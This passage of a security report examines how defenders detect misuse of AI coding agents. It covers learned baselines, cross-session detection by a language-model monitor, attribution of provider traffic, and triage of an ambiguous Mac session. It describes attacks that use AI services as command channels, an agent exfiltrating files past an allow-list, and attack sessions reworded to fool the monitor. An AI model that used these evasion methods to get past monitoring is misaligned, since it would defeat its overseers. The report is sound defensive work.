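For agents, the equivalent would be a baseline for each type of task. But splitting 600 sessions among 12 types leaves an average of only 50 per type, and a person or program has to label each session. Taking the label from the user's request is also unsafe when an intruder may have written that request.

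The comparison can also be narrowed by program. *ProvAgent* (2026) tied each profile to a program's identity and had far fewer false positives than several other anomaly detectors. Most of its remaining false positives came from programs that made similar system calls. Coding agents could well have this problem, because they all start the same shells and tools.

### When the agent shares its user's account

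When an agent signs in as its user, the account's sessions mix the agent's habits with the user's. In the worked example, 90 of 600 sessions opened a file that held a password. Suppose all 600 came from one administrator's account, where the administrator typed the commands in 500 sessions and the agent ran the other 100, including all 90 that opened such a file.

An intruder now logs in with the administrator's password and opens such a file by hand. This scores 2.7 bits against the mixed baseline, but would score 9.0 against the administrator's own 500 sessions, where it had never happened. The agent's legitimate activity has made the intruder's behaviour look normal.

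The mixture also causes false alarms, particularly when a person has just started using an agent. Sharad warns that a defender who judges agents by human standards risks very many false alarms, while one who treats agents as ordinary automation may miss anomalies.

Process ancestry can separate the agent's sessions from others if the agent runs on a monitored machine. Cloud logs often can't, so giving the agent its own account is more dependable. Neither method would help much against an intruder who works through the agent itself, because that activity would be counted in the agent's baseline.

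### When the intruder was there first

If the three sessions that contacted the rare address in the worked example were an intruder's, the baseline already includes them, and the next contact scores 7.2 bits instead of the 9.2 it would score without them. With 30 such sessions among the 600, it would score only 4.3.

Schonlau and colleagues dealt with this by setting a stricter standard for learning than for raising an alarm. The method based on unfamiliar commands raised an alarm when a block scored above 0.23, but learned only from blocks that scored below −0.05. Another method added a block to the profile only if neither it nor the blocks before and after it had raised an alarm.

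If the baseline never learns from high-scoring activity, the range of behavior it treats as normal narrows with each update. A threshold calculated from that range also falls, until ordinary variation exceeds it. This affected one of the six methods so badly that it worked better with no relearning at all, although two others improved with relearning despite the risk of absorbing an impostor's commands. A defender can limit the problem by letting the baseline learn from high-scoring sessions that an analyst has investigated and cleared.

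It also helps to inspect rare features by hand before accepting a first baseline. For example, a list of addresses seen in fewer than five of 600 sessions may be short enough to read. Counting people as well as sessions would make the list more informative, because three colleagues who each used an address once are better evidence of normal work than one account that used it three times.

### When the activity spans many sessions

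An intruder may read a configuration file one day, list the databases on another and copy a table a week later. If the detector scores each session separately, it may rate all three actions too low to raise an alert.

Canale's combined detector keeps a running risk, r, for each user, device or service. A new signal of weight w raises it as follows:

new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

The risk halves every six hours, and the detector normally alerts at 0.7. Four signals of weight 0.3 in quick succession raise the risk to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, which triggers an alert. If the same signals arrive six hours apart, the risk never gets above 0.46, however many there are.

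Simply lengthening the memory works badly. When Canale raised the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, and the share of attacks found with false alarms limited to ten a day fell from 56% to 33%. Harmless oddities accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. Canale therefore recommends a separate detector for slow attacks. A weekly count of the different credentials an account has read might work.

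A language model could also read the sessions together. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with 26 invented attacks, each spread over many sessions, and 28 harmless scenarios, half of them designed to resemble attacks. One Claude model judged the messages in three ways. In a harder version, another model had reworded many of the suspicious sessions to look like authorised work.

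| What the model read | Attacks found | Attacks found after rewording | False alarms on the 14 attack-like scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| All messages together | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| A selection of up to 50 unusual messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

Reading everything was no better at finding the reworded attacks than reading one session at a time, apparently because the few messages that mattered were hard to spot among the harmless ones. Selecting the unusual messages first worked best on these attacks, which suggests that a rarity score could be more useful for choosing what to examine than for raising alerts by itself. The test was small and used one family of models, and even the best method misjudged 3 of the 14 lookalikes. The test also relied on users' messages, which EDR products don't normally record.

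### Are there error rates for real agent sessions?

No published study seems to give a false-positive rate for learned baselines on real agent sessions. *Behavioral Baselines* reports the same gap and advises scepticism about vendors' claims of detecting 80% or more. Pico writes that Exabeam, a security company, began selling behaviour analytics for agents in April 2026. Pico also illustrates a rival product with a trust score that falls from 0.82 to 0.54 when an agent starts reading unfamiliar files. This example shows only how the product should behave, and neither Pico nor Sharad gives error rates.

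The closest thing to a field measurement comes from Uber, where *ADR* processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be true, 17% to be true but not malicious (mostly the company's own security testers) and 49% to be false. Many of the false alerts came from complicated sessions, such as the analysis of a large codebase. The paper doesn't give the number of alerts, so the false-alarm rate per session is unknown. Twenty alerts a day would mean about 0.1% of sessions caused a false alarm, and 200 would mean about 1%.

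These figures also come from a different method. *ADR* has language models judge each session instead of comparing it with a learned baseline. Its true alerts most often concerned exposed credentials, which can be exposed without an intruder.

*ADR* had no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks in its developers' own benchmark. That is too few tasks to show that false alarms are rare, even though the result looks much better than those at Uber. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1.1% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 260 tasks, and at Uber's volume that rate would mean more than 100 false alarms a day.

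A proper test needs far more sessions, and some large collections now exist. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) assembled 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, including the users' requests and the agents' tool calls. Researchers could build a baseline from the earlier months and count false alarms in the later ones. Even if all 20,574 sessions produced no false alarms, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate was below about one in 6,900. The certainty would actually be lower, because sessions from the same repository resemble one another. The collection also lacks endpoint telemetry, and the developers whose sessions it contains had made their records public, so they may not be typical of people who administer company servers.

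The researchers would have to fix the threshold before looking at the later sessions, and the test period should include at least one model update. They should report false alarms per session and per day, with separate figures for new agents and shared accounts. To measure missed intrusions, they would need to add attacks of types that nobody had used to tune the detector. New types matter because Canale's best tuned detector found 97% of the attack types known when its rules were written, but only 30% of those added later.

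Evaluations should also explain what caused the errors. Most reports on detecting impostors didn't, which made the method's disappointing results hard to understand. That was one reason Maxion and Townsend returned to the Unix experiments in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*.

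## What does contact with outside services reveal?

A baseline can show that an address is new, but not whether it is harmless. To judge that, a defender has to find out what is at the address. It is usually an outside service, an internet service that another organisation runs, such as a model provider, a code host or a file-sharing site.

Whether a connection suggests that an AI agent is running is a separate question from whether it suggests misuse. If the failing web server connects to Anthropic, some program on it is probably using a language model. That matters on a server where nobody is allowed to run agents. But the connection looks the same whether the administrator or an intruder started the program.

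### Behavioural twins

Alternating model calls and shell commands can point to an agent, even a home-made one that no product list contains. But in *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis argue that this pattern is not enough to identify an agent, because an agent can have a behavioural twin. The twin is an ordinary program with the same processes and connections, except that it connects to a service that is not an AI model. For example, a script that queries a package registry every five seconds and passes commands to a shell is the twin of an agent that calls a model at the same interval.

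They describe what a defender can observe of a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Suppose an AI agent and an ordinary program behave identically, including in their process trees and the number, timing and volume of their connections. They differ only in names and addresses, such as the software's publisher and the host name of the remote service. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the ordinary program.

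Canale and Soulis admit that their argument is trivial when a program behaves exactly like an agent. In practice, it matters how many ordinary programs behave almost like one, and a developer's machine has plenty. They also accept that finer details might separate agents from similar programs. For instance, models usually send a reply in a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after the reply ends. Those details are also behaviour, so the argument rules out simple rules that look only for a connection and a shell, but not a better behavioural detector.

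### Testing the twins

In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested such rules on one Windows laptop. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept a connection to a real model provider and sent a harmless command to a shell every five seconds. The agents used invalid keys, so no model replied. Three more test programs were AI components, which use AI without being agents. One loaded software for running a model locally, one was a standalone MCP server, and one called a model but ran no commands.

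Three of the nine benign workloads were twins, which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but contacted two package registries and a Microsoft service. Five were developer tasks, such as installing a package or building a program. The last was a loop of ordinary commands that had inherited a setting containing the address of a model service.

The researchers ran everything five times and compared four detectors. One recognised only the names of known AI programs. A narrow behavioural rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. A broader version applied the same test to every program. The fourth was their own Agent Detector, which also tries to identify the remote service. These are the majority results when the detectors ran with an ordinary user's rights:

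| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as expected, but they also flagged an ordinary package installation. On the laptop, the broad rule correctly flagged Claude Code, but it also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer. The narrow rule's precision was 69%, but that depends on the mix of programs. If a machine ran ten workloads like these for every agent, precision would fall to about 14%.

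Agent Detector's perfect score is weaker evidence. It found ten of the agents in every run but the other two in only three runs out of five. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also corrected it after earlier versions made mistakes on the same test. One version wrongly flagged the loop with the inherited setting, and another missed all four agents whose providers sit behind shared delivery networks, so those five cases are no longer independent tests. The test also included only nine benign workloads. A detector that flagged 28% of such workloads would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the nine.

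I think the failure of the behavioural rules is the more reliable result, because it follows from the argument and one of the false positives was a routine task that nobody had designed to resemble an agent.

Agent Detector flagged the AI components because it reports AI use in general. Contact with a model provider suggests that a program uses a model, but chat clients also contact model providers. A program that both contacts a model and starts a shell is more likely to be an agent. Checking for both behaviors misses agents whose tools run inside their own process, such as those in Griggs's file tests.

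### How a connection is attributed to a provider

Windows keeps a table of open connections, which gives the process and the numeric address at the other end but not the name of the service. Agent Detector works out the name in two ways.

Agent Detector can use DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, to identify the AI provider behind a connection. When a program looks up a provider's name, Windows stores the answer for a short time. Agent Detector searches these stored answers for the names in its catalogue of 184 AI service entries and checks whether any of them recently pointed to the connection's address. It can also compare the address with ranges that a provider reserves for its own service. Anthropic publishes such ranges, so a connection to one of them can be identified without a DNS record.

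Many other providers use content-delivery networks, which serve different customers from the same addresses, so a connection to one of these addresses could be to a model provider or to an unrelated website. Agent Detector therefore gave these connections low confidence, and the four agents that made them counted as detected only because they also ran a shell.

The DNS answers also expire. For six minutes, Canale and Soulis kept an agent connected to each of four providers behind shared networks and scanned every 15 seconds. They repeated this three times. The agents stayed connected throughout, but no scan after 295 seconds could attribute a connection. DNS answers for OpenAI last at most a minute, and in one repetition no scan attributed the OpenAI connection.

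Agent Detector normally scans once an hour. If an agent opens one connection at a random moment and keeps it open, the next scan has about a 1 in 12 chance of arriving within five minutes and a 1 in 60 chance of arriving within one minute. An agent that reconnects often is easier to attribute because it looks up the name again. When agents closed their connections after each call, 25 of the 31 scans that found one connected also identified the provider.

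A scan can miss an agent that closes its connections, because none may be open when the scan runs. In a separate test, an agent contacted Anthropic every ten seconds and closed each connection after five seconds. Of 40 scans at random intervals, 15 detected it. If each hourly scan independently had the same chance of detecting the agent, all three scans in a three-hour session would miss it about 24% of the time.

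Continuous recording avoids much of this problem. Sysmon can log each DNS lookup together with the program that made it, so a defender doesn't have to catch the answer before it expires. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that fires when a process looks up a model provider's domain and then starts a shell. They did not test the rule, which would need far more stored telemetry than an hourly scan.

The absence of known AI traffic is poor evidence that a machine has no agents, and better timing doesn't help when the destination is not a known provider. A relay passes an agent's requests to a model under a different domain name. Agent Detector found an agent that used a relay named in a standard setting, but missed one whose script contained the relay's address. A local model makes no outside connection. The detector found the local-model agent partly because the model server used a familiar port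 (a numbered channel for network traffic). It also missed an agent inside a Linux environment on the same laptop and one that ran for only five seconds.

### What is normal from a laptop and from a server

To judge whether a connection suggests misuse, a defender needs to know what the service is for and whether the machine has a reason to use it. I haven't found measurements of normal traffic by type of machine, so the following are rough expectations that each company would have to adjust:

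| Type of service | Developer's laptop | Production server |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Normal where the company permits coding agents | Normal for an application that uses a model, otherwise unusual |
| Code hosts and package registries | Frequent downloads and uploads | Downloads during installations and releases, few uploads |
| Workplace SaaS, such as chat, tickets and documents | Normal in browsers and desktop applications, and through agents' tools | A few fixed links, such as alerts sent to a chat channel |
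| Tunnel and file-sharing services | Occasional, for showing unfinished work or sending large files | Rare, and usually in need of an explanation |

The laptop column is broad because agents have many legitimate destinations. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025), a rule for Macs, excludes more than 100 domains and domain patterns, including model providers, GitHub, package registries, project-management services, cloud storage and a site that supplies flag images. Elastic still expects false positives when vendors change their addresses or developers try new tools.

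A tunnel service is more worrying than a package registry because it gives a program on a private machine a public web address, through which outsiders may be able to reach the program. On a laptop, a tunnel may only mean that a developer wants to show a colleague an unfinished website, and Fishbein's data include an AI code editor that opened a tunnel during legitimate work. A production web server already has a public address, so it has less need for a tunnel.

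Contact with code hosts is harder to judge, because intruders can publish instructions on them too. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes malware that read a poem on GitHub to find its command server. Four words encoded the address, and the intruder changed them 11 times. Many of the infected servers ran software for managing or hosting language models. A server may connect to GitHub simply to fetch an update, but few company servers have any reason to contact a cryptocurrency-mining service. According to Lumen, the network company that found the campaign, contact with such a service was the main thing the first 900 victims had in common.

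### Why the pairing says more than the destination

Suppose a company has 2,000 laptops and 50 servers, and 1,200 of the laptops but none of the servers have contacted a model provider. The first contact from a server scores only 0.8 bits on the earlier rarity formula if the defender compares that server with all 2,050 machines. It scores 5.7 bits if the defender compares the server only with the other servers, because none of them has contacted the provider.

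It also matters which program makes the contact. Claude Code has an obvious reason to contact Anthropic, but an unknown program in a temporary folder doesn't. Elastic's *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* flags lookups of model providers by certain built-in system tools, by interpreters such as Python, or by unsigned programs in several folders where ordinary software seldom belongs. It exempts programs in the standard Windows installation folders and software with a trusted signature from Anthropic, Google or another listed publisher.

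Some of those exemptions are very wide. For example, the OpenJS Foundation, which signs Node.js, is a trusted publisher, so a script running in a genuine copy of Node.js would pass whether it was Gemini CLI or an intruder's own agent. Only the command line or process ancestry could distinguish the two.

Elastic's rule for unusual domains starts instead with a list of known AI tools and fires when one of them contacts a domain that does not appear in the previous seven days of matching traffic. The rule compares domains across all the monitored Macs, so one developer's use of a domain can keep it from firing for everyone else. It also matches the name of the program that opened the connection. If Claude Code starts a shell that runs a separate download tool, the connection belongs to that tool and the rule doesn't fire. Adding process ancestry to the rule would close this gap but produce more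 false positives.

A domain's ending is a weaker clue. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* (2025) treats endings such as .xyz as suspicious for AI tools and describes legitimate AI services as using well-established ones such as .com and .ai. Yet three of the model service addresses in Elastic's own lookup rule end in .xyz.

After investigating an intrusion, Microsoft published a search query that offers a simpler way to find odd pairings. For each program that connects to OpenAI's API, the query counts the connections, devices and days. A program that connects from 400 laptops is probably a common tool, while one that connects every day from a single server deserves a closer look. The query doesn't distinguish laptops from servers, so the defender has to add that information.

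### AI services as a channel for commands

In that intrusion, an AI service carried the intruders' commands. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that the company's investigators found in July 2025, on a network where the intruders had been present for several months. The backdoor fetched encrypted commands from OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom assistants, and posted the results back to it. Other malicious processes on the network ran inside developer utilities that the intruders had tampered with.

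The backdoor used the API only to pass messages. OpenAI's review found that the account had not used any of its models, so no language model was choosing the actions. In this case, contact with an AI provider was therefore not evidence of AI use, let alone of an agent. The connection still looked like AI traffic, and Microsoft's query could have made it stand out if few other devices ran the same program. OpenAI disabled the key and the account.

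Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) demonstrated a channel that needs neither a key nor an account. A test program opened the web version of Grok or Microsoft Copilot in a hidden browser window and asked the assistant to visit a page the researchers controlled. The request carried information about the computer, and the assistant's answer contained a command from the page. The assistant's servers visited the page, so the computer's network records would show contact only with the assistant.

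The provider would have fewer ways to shut the channel down because there would be no account to suspend. But this was a demonstration, and Check Point's *Using AI for Covert Command and Control Channels* calls it a potential future technique. A browser contacting Copilot is normal, but a defender could still notice that an unfamiliar program had started a hidden browser component.

Darktrace's lab test with Claude Code shows that the pairing of program and destination can be much less useful for identifying misuse. According to Help Net Security, the operator left tasks in a shared text store on Anthropic's platform, where Claude Code read them and posted its results. It also uploaded a 1 GB file to Anthropic's file service. All the tasks and results passed through the address that Claude Code normally uses to reach its model. The activity resembles authorised work and involves the same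 program and remote service, but a different person is giving the tasks.

The test would still have left other evidence besides the background service mentioned earlier. The 1 GB upload may be unusually large for a session that mostly sends text. The agent also tried one password against a list of 190 possible user names inside the company network, which should look suspicious even if the outside traffic looks ordinary.

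Other malware does send requests to models. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that asks models from four providers to vote on its next action. Cisco Talos, the security team that found it, could not confirm that anyone had used it, because the sample contained only placeholder keys. Talos considers blocking the providers' domains impractical and recommends looking for an unfamiliar program that contacts AI providers, similar requests to several models within a short time, and messages to the chat service Discord from the same computer. These signs are stronger evidence together, since a developer comparing models might also send the same request to several of them.

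The account behind a request is no more reliable than the destination for telling legitimate use from misuse. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, reports on malware that can fall back on its victim's key. The provider's records would then show the requests as coming from a legitimate customer.

### Allow-lists, monitoring and privacy

A company can also restrict these connections with an allow-list, which blocks every destination not approved in advance. This suits servers, because most need only a few outside services. If the failing web server may contact only its update source and a payment service, an intruder cannot easily send the database to a file-sharing site. The administrator's agent can still work on the server if its harness runs on the administrator's laptop and connects over SSH. The laptop then contacts the model provider, so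 contact with the provider from the server remains suspicious.

On laptops, an allow-list is likely to interrupt legitimate work because agents keep needing new packages and documentation. Canale and Soulis also argue that blocking unapproved agents before the company can see them pushes people towards personal devices. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

Allow-lists also permit traffic to any customer's account on an approved service. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a test in which an agent restricted to approved domains uploaded its user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. Allow-lists that include cloud storage or code hosts have the same weakness, as does the long list of domains that Elastic's Mac rule ignores.

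Monitoring doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but an alert may come after the data has left. A reasonable compromise is to use allow-lists on servers and monitoring on laptops, and to block tunnel and file-sharing services by default on both, with exceptions for people who need them. These blocks would interrupt some legitimate work, but probably much less than an allow-list on every laptop would.

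A company could find out whose account receives the data by decrypting the traffic at a proxy, a server through which it routes outgoing connections. The proxy could then read the account key or the uploaded file. It could also read employees' prompts, source code and private messages, and any passwords that agents sent to their models. A proxy that kept only the account key would store much less, but it would still have to decrypt the rest.

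Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or files, and it records only the host part of a configured service address. Even so, Canale and Soulis warn that hourly findings together form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. European data-protection law requires a company to collect only the data it needs for its purpose. Canale and Soulis also argue that a company can't rely on its employees' consent, because they are rarely free to refuse. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

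Leaving the traffic encrypted doesn't fully protect privacy either. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which researchers reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses from encrypted traffic and inferred the topic of 53%. So a company that analysed message size and timing closely enough to detect misuse might learn a good deal about what its employees had asked.

Restricting what a key can do avoids some of this intrusion. In Darktrace's test, a standard API key gave access to the shared text store, but Darktrace's chief AI officer says the credentials from an ordinary sign-in (OAuth) would not have. He also thinks it matters whether customers can see what programs write to such a store. A record of those writes could expose unexpected activity in a customer's own account without the customer having to decrypt all of its employees' traffic, but it would not cover uploads to an intruder's account.

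## How is one ambiguous session judged when the signals are combined?

Command lines, baselines and destinations are each weak evidence, and an analyst usually has to judge several of them together. Elastic describes a case from July 2026 in which a developer's Mac set off many kinds of alert over four days. In the main session, shells under Claude Code made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet. Elastic could not establish whether this was an intrusion.

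### Four days on a developer's Mac

On 20 July, Elastic's product classed two VPN programs on the Mac as malicious, though Elastic notes that such verdicts can be noise. The next day, a Python script requested data from an analytics service. On 22 July, alerts jumped for a rule that records which programs AI tools start. That rule also covers routine commands, so the jump may only mean that the agent was busier.

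In the main session, on 23 July, Claude Code ran with a permission-bypass flag. A shell running under it repeatedly requested a web application's login page until it responded. The shell then sent a user name and password, downloaded a summary and kept only the spending figure. The application's address belonged to localhost.run, a free tunnel service.

The session also started Cloudflare's tunnel program, which gave a service on the Mac a second public address, and sent a login there too. A third tunnel program, ngrok, was in the project folder. The session created LaunchAgents, start-up items that macOS runs for a user. Their names referred to a server, several tunnels and a watchdog (a program that checks whether others are still working). The watchdog ran every 60 seconds, apparently to keep the public link alive.

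Every step has an innocent explanation as well as a suspicious one. The last column gives the fact that would do most to separate them:

| Step | As an intrusion | As administration | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel software and more agent activity | An intruder brings in tools for remote access | The developer installs a VPN and uses the agent more | Who installed the programs |
| Permission-bypass flag | An intruder wants the agent to act without the user's approval | The developer is tired of approving commands | Who started the agent, and from which program |
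| Login sent to a tunnel address | Someone tries a stolen password | The developer tests a dashboard from outside | Whether the address leads back to this Mac, and whose password it is |
| Local service published | An outsider gets a way past the firewall | The developer shares the dashboard | Who connected through the tunnel |
| Start-up items | The intruder's access survives a restart | The dashboard stays online overnight | Whether the developer asked for a lasting link |

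The flag in Elastic's example, `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, this variant only makes bypass mode available, and someone still has to switch to it during the session. The command line can't show whether anyone did. Elastic may have seen other flags as well.

The login looks worse at first, because a program that keeps contacting an address until it gets an answer resembles malware checking in with its operator, and the script contained a Cyrillic status word meaning "check". But a developer who has just opened a tunnel also has to wait for it to work, and the Cyrillic is only surprising if the Mac's user doesn't normally write in it. One of the start-up items had "lhr" in its name, which matches the domain localhost.run uses for its free addresses. This suggests the first tunnel also led back to the same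 Mac, in which case the password was probably for the developer's own application.

These details point somewhat more to a developer who wanted to keep an advertising dashboard online than to an intruder, but Elastic leaves the case undecided. Endpoint telemetry doesn't capture most of the facts that would settle it. Elastic's account doesn't mention calling the developer or checking the session transcript, but a phone call might supply nearly all of those facts, and the transcript that Claude Code normally saves on the machine should contain the original request.

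If the developer did ask for all this, the alerts were what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) calls benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern, and an analyst can dismiss the alert only after checking the local circumstances.

Elastic advises defenders to keep serious outcomes "loud", so an alert about a tunnel, a start-up item or a password sent over the network should keep its high priority even if Claude Code or Cursor is in the process ancestry. Elastic treats the far more numerous alerts about agents' child processes as background until one of those outcomes appears. It also recommends that analysts record both readings when the evidence supports two.

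### Rules that link events

No single rule covered the whole sequence on the Mac, so the analysts had to assemble it themselves. Some products can do part of this work with rules that require several related events. Sysdig's *Defending the battlefield* (2026) gives an example for containers. The rule makes two observations:

1. A terminal shell opens in a container.
2. A package manager, which is a program that installs software, starts.

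The rule fires only if both processes have the same session number, which Linux processes normally inherit from the program that started them. A shell alone may belong to a developer debugging an application, and many installations are routine. The two together are more suspicious, particularly in a production container that nobody is supposed to change by hand.

But an agent repairing a container could easily do both. Sysdig also considers it almost certainly an attack when someone opens a shell, downloads a program to the temporary folder and runs it. That may be true of most production containers, but it is too strong for a developer's machine. Codex was attempting much the same thing when it tried to download and run the Python installer. Sysdig reports that 70% of organisations use linked rules, but not how many false alarms those rules raise.

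A rule can also fail to link related events. If a coding agent's harness gives each short-lived shell its own session number, Sysdig's rule won't connect a shell from one pass with an installation from the next. Tracking process ancestry can fail in a similar way. In Elastic's case, ngrok first ran under a shell and later under launchd, the macOS program that runs start-up items, so a rule that followed only Claude Code's descendants would have lost track of it. The defender could instead connect the two runs by recording which session wrote the start-up item and which program it starts.

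Signals can also be linked more broadly, through accounts and devices. In one of Canale's simulations, a detector let suspicion about an account spread to the devices and services connected with it. With at most ten false alarms a day, it found 81% of the attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, compared with 62% using the same signals without the links. For attacks within one layer, the links raised detection only from 63% to 66%. They also gave analysts more to read, because one attack raised alerts on every identity it touched.

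### When three signals count as one

An analyst who has linked several signals still has to decide how much they add up to. The earlier precision calculation has an equivalent form that uses odds, which makes it easy to include one piece of evidence at a time:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a signal is in a malicious session than in a legitimate one. Suppose again that one session in 10,000 is malicious, so the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9,999. Three independent signals, each 20 times more likely under misuse, multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. The odds become 8,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 44%.

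Signals are independent if the presence of one doesn't change how likely the others are, both among legitimate sessions and among malicious ones. Suppose each of the three signals appears in 40% of malicious sessions and 2% of legitimate ones. If they are independent, all three appear together in 6.4% of malicious sessions and 0.0008% of legitimate ones. If one session in 10,000 is malicious, then 10,000 sessions contain an average of 0.064 malicious sessions and 0.08 legitimate ones with all three signals.

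Now suppose a single task produces all three signals whenever it produces any. About 200 of the legitimate sessions then have the full set, compared with an average of 0.4 malicious ones. The probability of misuse is about 0.2%, exactly what it would be after one signal. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes:

| Relation between the signals | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misuse |
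|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 8,000 | 44% |
| Second and third each only twice as likely under misuse, given the earlier signals | 80 | 0.8% |
| All three follow from one task | 20 | 0.2% |

The session on the Mac seems much closer to the bottom row than to the top. A request to keep a dashboard online would explain the tunnel, the test login and the start-up items. Several of the alerts followed from the same decision to use free tunnels. One of Elastic's rules fired on the unusual ending of a tunnel address, another fired on a connection to a suspicious web service, and its malware detection flagged ngrok. VirusTotal, a site that collects verdicts from many security products, had also flagged the domain of one of the tunnel services.

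Elastic's researchers also found the Mac in two ways, one starting from a domain's reputation and the other from behaviour alerts. Both led to traces of the same activity, so the second added little confirmation.

To weigh the start-up items, an analyst would need to know how much more common they are in malicious sessions with a tunnel than in legitimate sessions with a tunnel. Nobody seems to have measured this for coding agents. The calculation should also include evidence of innocence. For example, if a matching work ticket were 50 times as likely in a legitimate session as in a malicious one, finding one would reduce the 44% to 1.6%.

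Canale measured how the choice of method affects false alarms, using the same signals from rules and baselines each time:

| How the detector combined the signals | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found with at most ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used only the strongest signal | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Added the scores | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Used the running-risk formula without discounts | 62% | 290 | 10% |
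| Counted agreement only between separate detectors | 58% | 78 | 18% |
| Discounted signals that fire often | 62% | 30 | 49% |

Simple addition found many attacks but raised so many false alarms that the attacks were hard to pick out. Not treating two rules from the same detector as independent evidence removed nearly three-quarters of the false alarms that the undiscounted formula raised, while finding slightly fewer attacks. Discounting common signals worked even better, but it doesn't solve the problem on the Mac, because start-up items and tunnels might both be rare and still come from one request.

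Combining evidence is worthwhile when the signals are separate. In another of Canale's tests, each attack was three faint anomalies a few hours apart. The discounting method found 70% of these attacks, while rules that checked one event at a time found 25%. The simulation planted the anomalies separately, which is the most favourable case for combining them.

### Choosing a response

The probability of misuse is only part of the decision. If stopping a session prevents all further harm, stopping it makes sense when:

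probability of misuse × cost of letting misuse continue > probability of legitimate work × cost of interrupting it

At 44%, this holds if misuse would cost more than about 1.25 times as much as the interruption. At 0.2%, misuse would have to cost about 500 times as much. The possible responses have very different costs when they are wrong:

| Response | If the work was legitimate | If it was misuse |
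|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost no cost | The intruder carries on |
| Notify the user | A short interruption | The user may recognise the problem, or the notice may warn the intruder |
| Ask for approval | The task waits | An intruder at the keyboard can approve the request |
| Suspend the process | Work stops but can usually resume | The intruder loses time, and the evidence in memory survives |
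| Kill the process | Unfinished work may be lost or left half done | The process stops, but evidence in memory disappears |

Companies are wary of the last two when software makes the decision. Sysdig reports that 75% of organisations have configured automated responses, but only 27% have enabled them. It attributes the gap to fear of a catastrophic interruption to the business. Sysdig argues that this caution is also risky, because it has seen AI-assisted attackers gain administrator access in eight minutes. It expects linked rules to make automated responses easier to trust, but gives no error rates that would let a company check this.

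Morin (2026) reports in *Cloud security has hit its human limits* that the number of organisations that automatically kill processes after certain detections rose by 140% from the previous year. She doesn't give the starting number, so these organisations could still be a small minority.

Killing the shell on the Mac would have achieved little, because the start-up items would probably have kept the tunnels running. Killing Claude Code as well would have interrupted the developer without closing the public link. It would have been better to block the tunnels and disable their start-up items, leave the agent running, and phone the developer. If the work was legitimate, somebody would have lost access to a dashboard for an hour or so. That disruption is small enough compared with the harm that could come from leaving the dashboard open to the internet to justify acting even when misuse is unlikely.

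Asking for approval is easy, but people tend to say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a controlled test, 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command disguised as a routine request only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that some users avoid the constant prompts with the permission-bypass flag, so asking too often can remove the check altogether.

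In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and it caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. That result comes from Anthropic, which sells the feature. By default, auto mode blocks any tunnel that would make a local service public, but a user can clear the block by naming the specific action. A tunnel opened in this mode is therefore better evidence that someone at the keyboard asked for it. That person could still be an intruder, and Anthropic warns that the mode doesn't guarantee safety.

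A user is more likely to think about a security team's question than about the fiftieth prompt of the day if the question comes rarely and describes the whole session ("Did you mean to publish this dashboard permanently?"). The team should ask by phone or in person, since an intruder who controls the account could answer an on-screen message.

### Letting a language model sort the alerts

Language models can do some of this checking before an analyst sees the alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested whether models could separate true alerts from false ones in two public datasets. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one and 34 of 35 in the other, and it recognised all 80 false alerts across both. With a sample of only 80, its true error rate on false alerts could still be almost 4%. Half the alerts in the larger set were also real attacks, a far higher share than a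 company would normally see.

Canale ran a harder test with legitimate events that resembled attacks, such as engineers using emergency access during an incident, nightly backups and launches of new services. None was a coding-agent session, so the results may not carry over exactly.

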